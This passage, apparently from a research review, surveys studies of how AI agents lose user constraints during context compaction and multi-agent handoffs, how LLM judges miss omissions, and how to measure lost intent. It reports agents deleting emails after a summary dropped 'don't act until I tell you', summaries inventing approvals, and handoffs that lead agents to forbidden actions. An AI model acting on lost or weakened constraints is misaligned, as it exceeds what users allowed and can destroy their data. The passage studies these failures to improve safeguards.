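The differences between models probably account for part of the rise. At the setting that triggered compaction earliest, GPT-5.3-Codex summarised its work about 28 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times. The later summaries therefore come mostly from the models that omit the most, so the average would rise even if no model got worse during a run. The losses still look real, because one of the researchers read 110 of the summaries without seeing the judge's verdicts and reached mostly the same ones. Where the two differed, the judge's verdict was usually too lenient.

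Despite these losses, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex also held steady on ProgramBench, but on a test of reproducing research papers its score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 with the earliest compaction. A score for the finished work can't show whether the agent still had its rules, since agents in the tests by Huang and colleagues completed their tasks without them.

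Other studies suggest that compaction can harm the work as well. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operated simulated apps and could look up any lost information again. Success still fell as the researchers shrank the space for history, and agents began to fail sometimes at tasks they had solved reliably. They made more errors and repeated more steps just after a compaction. But these agents had room for at most 16,000 tokens, a tenth of the smallest limit that Salle and colleagues used.

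In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), twelve newer models had to finish tasks from summaries of partly completed runs. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 68.5%, and the average was 56.7%. All the original runs had succeeded, though some might have failed on a second attempt even without compaction.

### Why another study found 17%

Wang and colleagues found that only 17% of instructions survived compaction. Their test is named CONPACT in the current version of the study and COMPINT in the earlier version that Salle and colleagues cite.

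The test covers "side constraints", instructions that affect how an agent carries out a task but not the task's main goal. The researchers wrote 15 of these, including "Don't open or read any file in the confidential folder". They inserted each one into the first user message of long histories of chat, tool use and web research. They then compacted the histories in eight ways and used an LLM judge to look for the instruction in the result.

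The 17% is an average of very different results. Grouping the published figures by method gives the following averages.

| Compaction method | Instructions that survived |
|---|---|
| Two methods that cut text without writing a summary | About 0% |
| Four set-ups using open-weight models | 9% |
| Two set-ups using GPT-5.4-mini | 50% |

The choice of instructions also matters. More than a third of the instructions in the real coding sessions were feature requirements, which usually survive, whereas Wang and colleagues tested none. About 64% of the process instructions and scope exclusions in the real sessions survived, which is still far more than 17%.

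The chat histories that Wang and colleagues used were also artificial. Each joined about 128 separate conversations, and the inserted instruction was usually unrelated to them. A model could easily assume that a rule from the first conversation no longer applied, even though the rule's opening words applied it to the rest of the session. But artificial histories don't fully explain the losses, because when the researchers tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests, no method preserved more than 28.6% of them. That test did not include GPT-5.4-mini.

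The judges also applied different standards. Wang and colleagues required the summary to state the rule as an instruction, while Salle and colleagues accepted a clear implication.

The model that writes the summary may matter most. In ProgramBench, every model had the same rules and summarising instructions, but Claude Opus 4.6's summaries kept 83% of the rules and GPT-5.3-Codex's kept 9%. That difference is larger than the gap between the two studies' survival rates of 81% and 17%, so neither is a general rate.

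### Headings and position

Wang and colleagues compared two sets of instructions for writing summaries, one from the coding agent Pi and one from Anthropic. Only Pi's includes a heading for constraints and preferences. The table shows how many of the inserted instructions GPT-5.4-mini kept with each set.

| Type of history | With the heading | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Web research | 98.0% | 26.0% |
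| Tool use | 88.4% | 53.7% |
| Chat | 6.7% | 28.3% |

The heading may have helped with research and tool use, but it didn't help with chat. The two sets of instructions also differ in other ways, so the heading may not explain either result. In a cleaner test on the chat histories, the researchers asked for every lasting constraint to be preserved and stated explicitly, adding this request to Anthropic's version. The share of constraints that survived rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with one open-weight model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another, so most were still lost.

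An instruction's position also had a large effect. In the tool-use histories, one set-up kept 36% of instructions placed in the first user message, 57% when the same instructions were in the middle and 80% when they were in the last message before compaction.

In the real coding sessions, the age of the instructions could explain some of the losses that Salle and colleagues attribute to instruction type. If users tend to explain how they want the agent to work at the start and describe features as they go along, process instructions would be older on average when compaction happens. Wang and colleagues kept the position fixed and still found that process instructions survived least often on average. But they tested only three instructions of each type, and in some histories instructions about which actions to take did just as badly.

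### Does the agent then break the rule?

An agent that has lost a rule may never get a chance to break it. To test what happens when it does, Wang and colleagues asked an agent to go through an inbox of 460 emails and suggest which to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

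The summary omitted the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 (37%), compared with two of the 25 (8%) in which the summary kept the instruction. This comparison is weaker than the number of sessions suggests, because the 100 sessions continued from only 20 summaries. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the agent sometimes deleted emails even when it had the instruction.

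Salle and colleagues found weaker evidence of harm. In ProgramBench, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases when the summary had omitted it, compared with 0.3% when the summary had kept it. In the real coding sessions, they broke seven of the 24 omitted instructions that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). Both differences could be due to chance. Half of the omitted instructions never became relevant again. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's violations came before its first compaction, so lost rules can't explain them.

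The inbox task may have produced more violations because deleting emails was the obvious next step after listing which ones to delete. Tidying a folder with suspected duplicates is similar, because an agent that has lost the instruction "check with me before you delete anything" still has a reason to delete.

### When a summary makes a claim stronger

Summaries can also alter the conclusions an agent has reached. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a coding session in which another AI model played the user. The user wanted to know why text copied from a terminal window contained unwanted line breaks and how to fix it. The agent decided to fix this by cleaning up the text as it was copied, but compaction came before it wrote the code. The decision was in the agent's private reasoning, which the model writing the summary did not see.

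The researchers restarted the session 35 times from just before the compaction. In 26 of the 35 summaries, the model stated flatly that the fix was impossible, although the visible record had left the question open. The agent stuck to its original decision in 13 of the 35 runs, compared with all 15 runs without compaction. Some agents then treated the summary's claim as something they had established themselves, including one that repeated it and added "Confirmed."

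When the researchers used their own compaction method, which keeps the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word, the agent stuck to its decision in 24 of 35 runs. All these results come from one session, which they chose because compaction had gone wrong in it. In these runs, how firmly the summary ruled out the fix also had no clear connection with what the agent did next. When they repeated the test with a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, all 20 summaries presented the work as a finished investigation that had found no such fix, and the agent abandoned its decision every time.

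### Still mentioned, but no longer binding

A *handoff* is the text one agent gives another so that the second can continue the task. It has many of the same risks as a summary, and the receiving agent may never have seen the original request.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between information that a handoff still mentions ("semantic availability") and information that still governs what the next agent does ("operational preservation"). In the paper's main example, an agent has to send a summary to a supplier before a deadline, but the security review has not approved it. The handoff mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

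They describe a binding condition with four fields. Applied to "check with me before you delete anything", the fields would be:

- **Stop status:** the agent must not delete anything yet.
- **Prerequisite:** the user has to agree first.
- **Authority:** only the user can give that agreement.
- **Fallback:** in the meantime, the agent can list the files it thinks are duplicates.

"The user would like to be consulted about deletions" mentions the subject but states none of the four clearly.

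In each test, one agent saw all the information and correctly identified a condition that blocked an action. A model then wrote a handoff under one of several kinds of pressure, and another agent chose what to do. That agent could see the handoff and the goal, but not the full policy or whether anyone had given approval. The table shows the main ways rewriting weakened the condition.

| How the handoff treated the condition | Condition lost its force | Next agent chose the forbidden action |
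|---|---|---|
| Passed it on in full | 0% | 0% |
| Summarised it several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Surrounded it with repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited a similar case or an earlier exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Leaving the approval to the next agent led to the most forbidden actions, although repeated summarising weakened more of the conditions. In a separate test of summarising, a light summary weakened 25% of conditions but led to no forbidden actions, so the damage can grow before anyone sees it. A longer chain weakened all of the conditions, and the next agent chose the forbidden action in up to 83.3% of runs. The longer chains also used more pressure and a different format, so the number of steps may not be the only cause.

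To test a repair, the researchers added some or all of the four fields back to 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and gave each version to two agents.

| What the researchers added | Agent recognised the condition | Agent chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields | 99.2% | 0% |
| All except the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except one of the other fields | 90.6% to 92.2% | 0% |

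The instruction to stop mattered most. In another test, adding only this stop status to the handoff reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0%, while adding only the prerequisite, which told the agent that approval was missing, reduced them to 73.4%.

The set-up partly explains that result, because the receiving agents were told to treat an explicit block as binding and a caveat as optional. A more cautious agent might have stopped at the caveat. Telling the agents to check for authorisation cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, with no change to the handoffs. Someone who looked only at the agents' actions would then have seen no sign that the handoffs were damaged.

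The tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of possible actions, and the researchers created the pressures. The percentages therefore show what those pressures can do to a condition when the receiving agent can't check the source, but not how often ordinary handoffs go wrong.

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) studied handoffs without that kind of pressure. One agent divided a set of factual questions among others, which searched the web and reported back. For facts too recent for the models to know, accuracy was 66% when the first agent had to delegate every question and 75% when a single agent did all the searching. The first agent often added wrong details to its instructions. Asked for the release year of a book called *The Calamity Club*, it told another agent to look for a film. Information also got lost on the way back. In one case,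 an agent couldn't open a web page but didn't report the problem, and the first agent kept sending the same request. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may delegate better.

### How the predictions from medicine hold up

The evidence from clinicians' notes led to five predictions about what agents' plans would lose. The studies in this section test summaries and handoffs instead of first plans, but the losses could have the same causes.

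| Prediction | Evidence from summaries and handoffs |
|---|---|
| Items with no slot in the format disappear | Mixed: a heading for constraints went with better survival in two of three types of history |
| Limits on how to do the work disappear | Supported for summaries in coding sessions |
| Reasons disappear | Untested |
| Doubts disappear or become facts | Seen in one agent's findings, but untested for users' doubts |
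| The format attracts additions | Additions occur, but nobody has tested whether the format causes them |

The prediction about limits has the best support. Woolford and Suzuki also cite Gamage (2026), who found that in long conversations agents lose track of prohibitions faster than requirements to do something. But agents often drop limits even when their instructions tell them to keep constraints, so the lack of a slot for limits can't be the only cause. The effect of position also supports the rival explanation that agents lose whatever came early in a long conversation, regardless of the type of instruction.

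In the handoff study, Sun and colleagues found that firm requirements became optional, as the requirement to confirm deletions did in the folder plan ("Confirm deletions where appropriate"). This change was not among the predictions, which were that a user's guess would become a fact, as the possible duplicates did in the same plan.

Additions can be as dangerous as omissions. Woolford and Suzuki cite Chu (2026), who found that agents' summaries sometimes contained permissions unsupported by the history, and that these false approvals led to unauthorised actions. A clinician's template can similarly insert an examination nobody carried out, but an agent may act on an invented approval immediately.

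None of these studies counted reasons separately. Salle and colleagues sorted instructions into seven categories, none of which covered the purpose behind a request, so a summary could leave out that purpose without affecting their figures. Their coding sessions contain both the users' words and the summaries that replaced them, so researchers could check whether the summaries kept the reasons.

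## Can a checker notice what a restatement left out?

An LLM judge that compares the restatement with the original before anyone acts on it finds wrong statements much more easily than missing ones, because a wrong statement gives it something to check.

Suppose a judge is checking the plan for the family's shared folder. It reads "Sort files by type", doesn't find that in the request, and reports an addition. The plan also leaves out Dad's letters, which the request mentioned, but nothing in the plan leads the judge to look for them. To find that omission, it has to look for each sentence of the request in the plan. If it is told only to check whether anything is missing, it may never do this.

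### Language models and missing text

*Absence Bench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests this weakness directly. Models get a document and a copy with parts removed, and must identify the missing parts. The documents are poems, sequences of numbers, and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). An ordinary file-comparison tool could do this perfectly, but the best model on the leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 out of 100. It scored 95.4 on number sequences, 87.3 on poems and 30.9 on pull requests (results table reproduced in Willison, 2025). Models may have done better on number sequences because a missing number can leave a visible jump.

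Models are much better at noticing insertions than omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites scores from the same benchmark of 86.2% to 99.5% for inserted text, and an average drop of 56.9% for removed text. Fu and colleagues trace the problem to attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates pieces of text to each other. A gap contains no text to relate. When the researchers put a marker at each gap, the models recovered much of the loss. A real checker can't use this remedy, because whoever placed the markers would already have to know what was missing.

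Newer models seem to have improved less at noticing omissions than their raw scores suggest. The leaderboard for AbsenceBench (*Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*) can't settle this, because in June 2026 models from early 2025 still held its top places. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence, from models reviewing answer keys that contained a wrong answer or lacked a right one. Small models found the wrong answers six to seven times as often as the missing ones. For a frontier model the ratio was only about 1.5, but that model also proposed additions to keys that were already complete. On one type of key, its success rate for missing answers was no higher than its false-alarm rate, and on the other type it was lower.

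### Building notes with a known omission

These tests are simpler than checking a restatement, which rewords the original and may leave some of it out on purpose. To test judges more realistically, Fox and colleagues, who also ran the census of AI scribes, needed medical notes that were certainly missing a particular fact.

They first considered using clinicians' notes as the standard of a complete note. They compared 98 such notes from two public collections with the transcripts, and every note differed in some way that mattered. The notes averaged 10.7 such differences in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, 56% of the differences of any size were missing facts. Some notes also turned a doubt into a certainty, such as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

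The researchers therefore made their own *reference lists*, which itemise everything the speaker established so that someone can check a restatement against them. For each consultation, a model that saw only the transcript listed the facts a complete note should contain, each with a short supporting quotation. Where the transcript was ambiguous, the list had to stay ambiguous too. Other model calls then looked for unsupported facts, trivial facts and important omissions. The researchers tested the procedure on consultations whose facts people had already written down, and the lists that passed these checks recovered 646 of the 650 facts.

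Next, the researchers used each list to correct the clinician's note until it was complete, then made a flawed copy by removing one fact. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, so deleting a sentence often left the fact in the note. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed a check by other models. The final test had 150 notes with the fact completely removed, 86 with a fragment of it left and 57 with a second full statement of it left. For comparison, it also had 202 notes with something added or altered instead.

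Two models from different companies graded each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral, and the researchers used the lower grade when the models disagreed. Without written criteria, models barely agreed (kappa 0.18). With criteria, kappa rose to 0.66, though the researchers had also changed one of the models and the set of facts. A physician on the team graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades. The physician chose the same grade for 14 facts and differed by one grade on the other six.

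### How well ordinary judges did

Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a judge that read the whole transcript and the whole note. The versions differed in whether the judge had to look for missing information as well as unsupported statements, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether the researchers asked it once or eight times. The table shows how often three of these judges rated the flawed note below the intact version, with ties counted as half. A judge that guessed would score 0.5.

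| What the judge did | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Checked only for unsupported statements, gave a verdict once | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Also checked for missing information, gave a verdict once | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Also checked for missing information, gave a score eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 |

Across all eight versions, the scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

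In practice a judge has only one note, with no complete version to compare it with. The best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Judges that gave a verdict and looked for missing information flagged more than 40% of the notes with an omission, but also about 32% of the complete ones.

Changing the instructions helped only a little. In its product, the researchers' company, Composo, uses a judge whose instructions include the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line didn't help. Telling the judge to report omissions raised the share of flawed notes it caught from 13.1% to 25.6%, but it also flagged 12.1% of complete notes.

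The researchers ran these judges with reasoning turned off, to match the time and cost limits of ordinary use. When they let one judge reason at length, its score for omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67, so the figures in the table probably understate what a slower judge can do. Two of the designs also did much worse on omissions than on other errors when a Gemini model replaced the original model. Fox and colleagues cite a study by DeLucia and colleagues (2026) in which judges did little better than chance at telling whether medical chatbots' answers were complete.

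People may not share this weakness. In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and a similar share of the planted errors. But the physicians had no source document to check the replies against, which could explain why they caught so few errors. With one, they might have caught more errors than omissions.

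### List the facts, then check each one

The remedy that worked best replaced the single question of what the note left out with a separate check for each fact in the transcript. A model first lists those facts without seeing the note, and a model then decides whether the note contains each one. If the list includes "allergic to clindamycin", the model checking the note can look for that specific fact.

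The method derives from MED-OMIT (Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), which listed facts and weighted them by importance to measure omissions from medical summaries. Fox and colleagues tested whether the same approach could help a judge detect omissions, and how best to use the judge's answers.

Their main version, which worked in separate steps, listed about 39 facts per consultation, removed weak or duplicate ones, graded the rest by severity and checked each against the note. It then flagged any note that was missing a critical fact. The complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and the flawed notes 92.9%, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the percentage. On consultations set aside for testing, the critical-fact rule caught 20.6% of flawed notes, while a cut-off on the percentage caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

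A second version uses a single prompt that tells the judge to list the facts first and then check them. The prompt came from an automatic search for better instructions. The search ran without reasoning, and the prompt did poorly, but it worked once the researchers let the model reason.

| | Separate steps | One prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, all notes with an omission | 24.6% | 36.9% |
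| Caught, notes missing a critical fact | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False alarms on complete notes | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a warning contains | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation | A score below 10 |

Both versions still miss most omissions. The single prompt catches more at about a tenth of the cost, but its warning is only a general instruction to recheck the whole note. A user reviewing an agent's plan would find a specific warning more useful, such as one saying that the plan doesn't mention Dad's letters.

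The list accounted for only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall rating, its score for omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79.

The result calls for some caution because the researchers built the test in much the same way as the remedy, by listing facts from transcripts. To address this, they tried a cruder list-then-check method with different instructions and a different model to extract the facts. It distinguished the twins about as well. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the step-by-step version and an ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the step-by-step version every time. But the physician was a co-author, and ten notes is a small sample.

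The method suits short requests. The request about the family's folder contains fewer than ten points, so listing them takes little work, and each can be checked with a yes-or-no question. Salle and colleagues checked coding agents' summaries in a similar way, which makes their count of omissions more trustworthy than a count from a judge given a general instruction to find problems. But a list of what the user said can't include implicit requirements, such as which papers the solicitor needs.

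### What list-then-check still misses

When the note still stated the fact in full somewhere else, the step-by-step version caught none of the 57 cases and the single prompt caught four. A judge could reasonably pass such a note, since the fact is still there. But in 55 of the 61 cases in the full collection, the remaining statement was under a different heading, where someone who read only the relevant section would not see it.

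A plan could have the same fault if it mentioned Dad's letters in a background paragraph but left them out of the list of files the agent must not touch. A check that looks for a mention of the letters anywhere in the plan would pass it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but have not tested this.

The step-by-step version is also worse at finding added or altered content, because an invented statement doesn't remove any fact from the list. It scored 0.66, while the single prompt scored 0.98. Anyone who uses the step-by-step version also needs to check in the other direction, from the restatement back to the source.

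The results also depend on which facts count as critical. When the researchers also flagged notes that lacked a supporting fact, the step-by-step version caught 59.0% of flawed notes but wrongly flagged 35.7% of complete ones, since good notes leave out minor facts. Someone checking plans would also have to decide which facts are critical. Explicit prohibitions should probably always count, but it's less clear how to grade a reason or a passing doubt.

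Results on real AI-written notes were less clear. On 261 notes from the scribe census, the single prompt flagged 85.1% of those with a confirmed omission, but also 44.2% of those with no confirmed error. Some of the latter may contain real omissions, because the census used a strict standard for confirming errors. After the researchers reset the threshold, the prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5.2% of those with no confirmed error. The step-by-step version flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of them it identified the same missing fact as the census.

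### Translating a formal specification back

Comparing a request with a plan is fairly simple because both are in ordinary language. It is harder to compare a request with a formal specification, which states what a program must do in a language precise enough for a computer to check. A program called a verifier can prove that software meets its specification, but it isn't given the request. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a specification for sorting a list that requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

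Such faults are fairly common. Amster and colleagues cite Bursuc and colleagues (2025), who read the specifications in their own benchmark and found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth were badly translated from the task.

In *round-trip checking*, a model translates the formal text back into ordinary language so that a person or another model can compare the translation with the request. The table shows how this could work for a rule about deleting files. The symbol ⇒ means "only if", ∧ means "and", and f stands for any file.

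| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Request | You can delete duplicates, but check with me first and leave Dad's letters alone. |
| Formal rule | delete(f) ⇒ duplicate(f) ∧ approved(f) |
| Translation back | The agent may delete a file only if it is a duplicate and the user has approved. |
| Second formal rule, written from the translation | delete(f) ⇒ duplicate(f) ∧ approved(f) |

The formal rule omits the letters. A user who compared the translation with the request would see this, even if they couldn't read the formula.

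Some systems instead compare the two formal rules, because software can often prove whether two formulas mean the same thing, while comparing sentences takes judgement. In this example the two rules are identical, so the check passes even though both omit the letters. The second rule was made from a translation that had already lost them.

Comparing the sentences can fail too. If the model that translates the rule back was also given the request, it may copy the letters from the request even if the rule leaves them out. The names in a formula can also hide a mistake. If "duplicate" in the rule means only that two files have the same name, the translation may still use the word "duplicate", and the user will probably assume the files have the same contents.

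### Does the round trip help?

Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four formal languages. Some statements matched their requirement and others had deliberate errors. In about a third of the pairs, the researchers had reworded the statement without changing its meaning, so a judge couldn't succeed just by noticing edits. One model translated each statement into English without seeing the requirement, and another compared the translation with the requirement. Each score below is the average of the share of correct statements accepted and the share of faulty ones caught, across the languages.

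| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the requirement and the formal statement | 79.6% to 84.0% |
| Same judge, with a list of harmless rewordings and common errors | 83.0% to 88.9% |
| Round trip, with the same list | 87.9% to 93.1% |

Most of the gain came from accepting more of the correct statements. The round trip caught slightly more faulty statements than the judge with the same list in one language, and fewer in the other three. In Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, it caught 88.4% of them, compared with 95.9% for the judge.

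The benefit also depended on the judge. In a variant where the judge saw the formal statement as well as its translation, the weakest models gained up to 27 points over a plain judge. The strongest model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, did about as well without the translation if it had the list. When the translator could see the requirement, which was otherwise hidden from it, the share of faulty statements caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points.

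The direct judge did better in an earlier comparison that Amster and colleagues cite. In *Mathesis* (Yu and colleagues, 2025), it saw both texts and scored 0.85, while the round trip scored 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect. That study used only one model, DeepSeek-V3, but it tested formal statements that a model had written. The model's own mistakes are probably closer to real errors than the deliberate ones.

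*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) checked 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law by comparing formal versions of each rule. After automatic repairs, a separate language model flagged changes in the wording's meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as often among rules that failed the check as among rules that passed. It still flagged such changes in about 16% of the rules that passed. These figures are rough because the model tended to misjudge legal wording.

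One of the researchers also read 25 of the formal rules without knowing which had passed. One of the 14 that passed had a detail wrong, as did three of the 11 that failed, and none was seriously unfaithful, so most of the failures were false alarms. Exceptions were a recurring problem because the translation back sometimes turned an exception into a positive statement, and the second formal version then reversed its meaning. The same problem could affect an agent's instructions, since "Leave Dad's letters alone" is an exception to a rule about deleting files.

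Comparing the English texts more carefully may help a little. Monty, a tool described in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026), checks whether the translation includes every clause of the original and whether it adds anything, much like list-then-check in both directions. With a small model, the share of its answers that were correct rose from 75.0% to 91.6% on the main set of 416 tasks. But the number of correct answers rose only from 312 to 315, so nearly all of the gain came from withholding doubtful answers.

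Monty also runs tests on the code, so the round trip accounts for only part of its success. On its own, the clause-by-clause check scored 0.66 at ranking correct translations above incorrect ones, compared with 0.62 for a direct judge and 0.5 for guessing. In one example, the translation read that a stored item "equals the inserted element", which matched the request. But the formal version could crash if the inserted item was empty, and only a test of the code revealed this.

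A round trip helps even less when the request has two meanings. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026), all 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine passed a formal round trip. In a separate test, a model translated each requirement five times, and 12 of the requirements came out with more than one meaning. For example, one rule covered flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another covered "200 to 400 mL/min", so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200. A model that picks one reading and keeps to it will pass the round trip whether or not the writer meant that reading.

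The researchers had the model rewrite the 12 requirements until all five translations agreed. Agreement shows that the model interprets the new wording consistently, but that interpretation may be wrong. The system therefore shows each rewritten requirement to the user, who can correct it.

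## How could loss be measured for each kind of intent?

Nobody seems to have counted which kinds of intent agents' plans lose, although most of the methods for doing so exist. The design below combines them. It is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole. A researcher would:

1. Collect real requests and the plans that agents wrote from them.
2. Make a reference list of everything each user established, without looking at the plan.
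3. Label each item by kind, such as purpose or scope exclusion, and give it a weight for how much its loss would matter.
4. Mark each item as kept, changed in force or omitted.
5. Check every statement in the plan against the request to find additions.
6. Have agents work from the plans, to see whether the losses affect what they do.

The design counts items because counting incomplete plans would be uninformative, as it would be for clinicians' notes. For *Objectify, Don't Delete* (Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues, 2026), clinicians checked 2,062 facts from 40 recorded visits against notes that experts had written as models of good practice. All 40 notes left something out, so counting incomplete notes would not distinguish a note that omitted one fact from a note that omitted many.

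### Where the reference list comes from

A researcher could build the list from four sources, and each gives a different view of what the user wanted.

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded request | What the user said, word for word | What the user wanted but didn't say |
| Interview afterwards | Unstated purposes and preferences, and why the user didn't mention them | Whether the user already wanted something or thought of it in the interview |
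| Hidden full specification | Exactly what the agent wasn't told | Whether real users want those things or would put them that way |
| Finished work | Details the job turned out to need | Wishes that nobody fulfilled, and most purposes and doubts |

The recorded request is the natural place to check for omissions and changes of force, since both depend on what the user said. Salle and colleagues used it for their coding sessions, though their categories would have to be expanded to cover purposes, doubts and feelings.

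Interviews can recover implicit requirements. In *Doctor, please tell me it's nothing serious*, patients watched a recording of their own consultation and stopped it wherever something had made them more or less worried. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a similar method, in which people who had just written something with an AI assistant watched a replay that showed each AI suggestion as it appeared. Users could go through their own requests in the same way and explain why they wrote each sentence.

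An interview can create the wishes it is meant to record. The questionnaire in *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) asks whether an idea was "already on my mind" or "seeing it gave me the idea". It also asks what people wanted but never told the system, and whether they kept quiet because they couldn't put it into words or because it wasn't worth the effort. For *Open and hidden agendas of "asymptomatic" patients who request check-up exams*, reviewers looked for hints of unstated concerns in videos of consultations, but counted one only if the patient later confirmed it. To limit how much a plan influences the user's answers, the interviewer should talk to the user before the user sees it.

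People also misremember what they use AI for. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared people's own accounts with their chat logs. When people ranked some kinds of use in their top three, those uses were in the bottom three in their logs 40% of the time.

To use a hidden specification, a researcher writes out the whole task and gives the agent only part of it. Liu and colleagues did this for the payment example, so they knew exactly which requirements were missing from the instruction before any agent started. But the specification includes a doubt or a fear only if the researcher thought to invent one.

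The reference requirements that Zhou and colleagues recovered from accepted code showed that finished work has the opposite weakness. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) offers a partial remedy. A model lists the requirements in the written request without seeing the code, and separately lists the changes in the code without seeing the request. It then reconciles the two lists and sends an expert anything found only in the request, which would include things the user asked for and never got.

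For plans, the main list of requirements should come from the recorded request. Implicit requirements from interviews belong on a separate list, because a plan can't omit something the user never said.

### The formulas

For each kind of item *k*, let Nₖ be the number of items users established, Oₖ the number the plans omitted, and Fₖ the number whose force changed.

- **Omission rate** = Oₖ / Nₖ
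- **Change-of-force rate** = Fₖ / Nₖ
- **Additions** = a plain count, because there is no fixed number of things a plan could have invented

The weighted versions replace each count with a sum of weights, here 3 for critical, 2 for important and 1 for minor items. The weighted omission rate is the total weight of the omitted items divided by the total weight of all items.

The change-of-force rate could instead be a share of the items the plan still mentions. That would fairly measure how well the plan preserves the force of those items, but the rate would rise whenever the plan omitted more. Using Nₖ as the denominator throughout makes the shares kept, changed and omitted add up to 100%.

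### Scoring the folder plan

The request about the family's shared folder has eight items. The weights are one reasonable choice among several.

| Item | Kind | Weight | In the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the folder | What to produce | 3 | Kept |
| Clear out duplicates | What to produce | 2 | Kept |
| Finish by Thursday | Deadline | 2 | Kept |
| The solicitor has to find things | Purpose | 2 | Omitted |
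| Leave Dad's letters alone | Scope exclusion | 3 | Omitted |
| Check before deleting | Process instruction | 3 | Changed: weaker |
| Not sure about the duplicates | Doubt | 2 | Changed: a guess became a fact |
| Dreads opening the folder | Feeling | 1 | Omitted |

Without weights, the plan omits 3 of the 8 items (38%) and changes the force of 2 (25%). With weights, the omitted items account for 6/18 of the total weight (33%) and the changed items for 5/18 (28%). The plan also adds one item, sorting the files by type.

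These figures depend on how the researcher divides up the request. The earlier table of the same request and plan grouped the deadline with the tidying and the doubt with the duplicates. That left six items, and the plan omitted half of them. A sensible rule is to count two points separately whenever a plan could keep one and lose the other, and to divide the request before anyone reads the plan.

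The user's doubt is counted here as a change of force because the plan still mentions the duplicates the user was unsure about, but this is a borderline case. The plan leaves out "I'm not sure" entirely, so a rater could reasonably count the doubt as an omission, which would make the weighted rates 8/18 for omissions and 3/18 for changes of force. Either rule would work if all raters used the same one.

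A weighted average can also make a disastrous plan look good. If the plan had lost only the line about Dad's letters, its omission rate would be 3/18, or 17%, but the agent might still delete something irreplaceable. Researchers should also report how many plans lost at least one critical item.

### Should losing the dread count?

The user's dread doesn't affect where files go, but it does affect how the agent should confirm deletions. The folder plan includes that step, so leaving the dread out of the restatement should count as a loss.

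*CARE* (2026), a study of medical summaries, counts information as omitted only if it is both important and missing. Under that definition, if a rater thought the dread unimportant, the results would not show that the plan had left it out. It is safer to record first whether the item is in the plan and then, separately, how much it matters.

People differ on whether an omission matters. In *OmitEHR* (2026), clinicians reviewed possible omissions from AI-written summaries of hospital stays. They more often rejected one because the information wasn't important enough than because the summary already contained it.

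In the folder example, excluding the dread would lower the weighted omission rate only from 33% to 29%. Exclusion matters much more when feelings are measured separately, because excluding all such items would leave nothing to measure. If the user considered the dread critical and gave it a weight of 3, the weighted omission rate would be 40%. The user is the best person to set the weights, preferably before seeing the plan.

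### Can raters agree?

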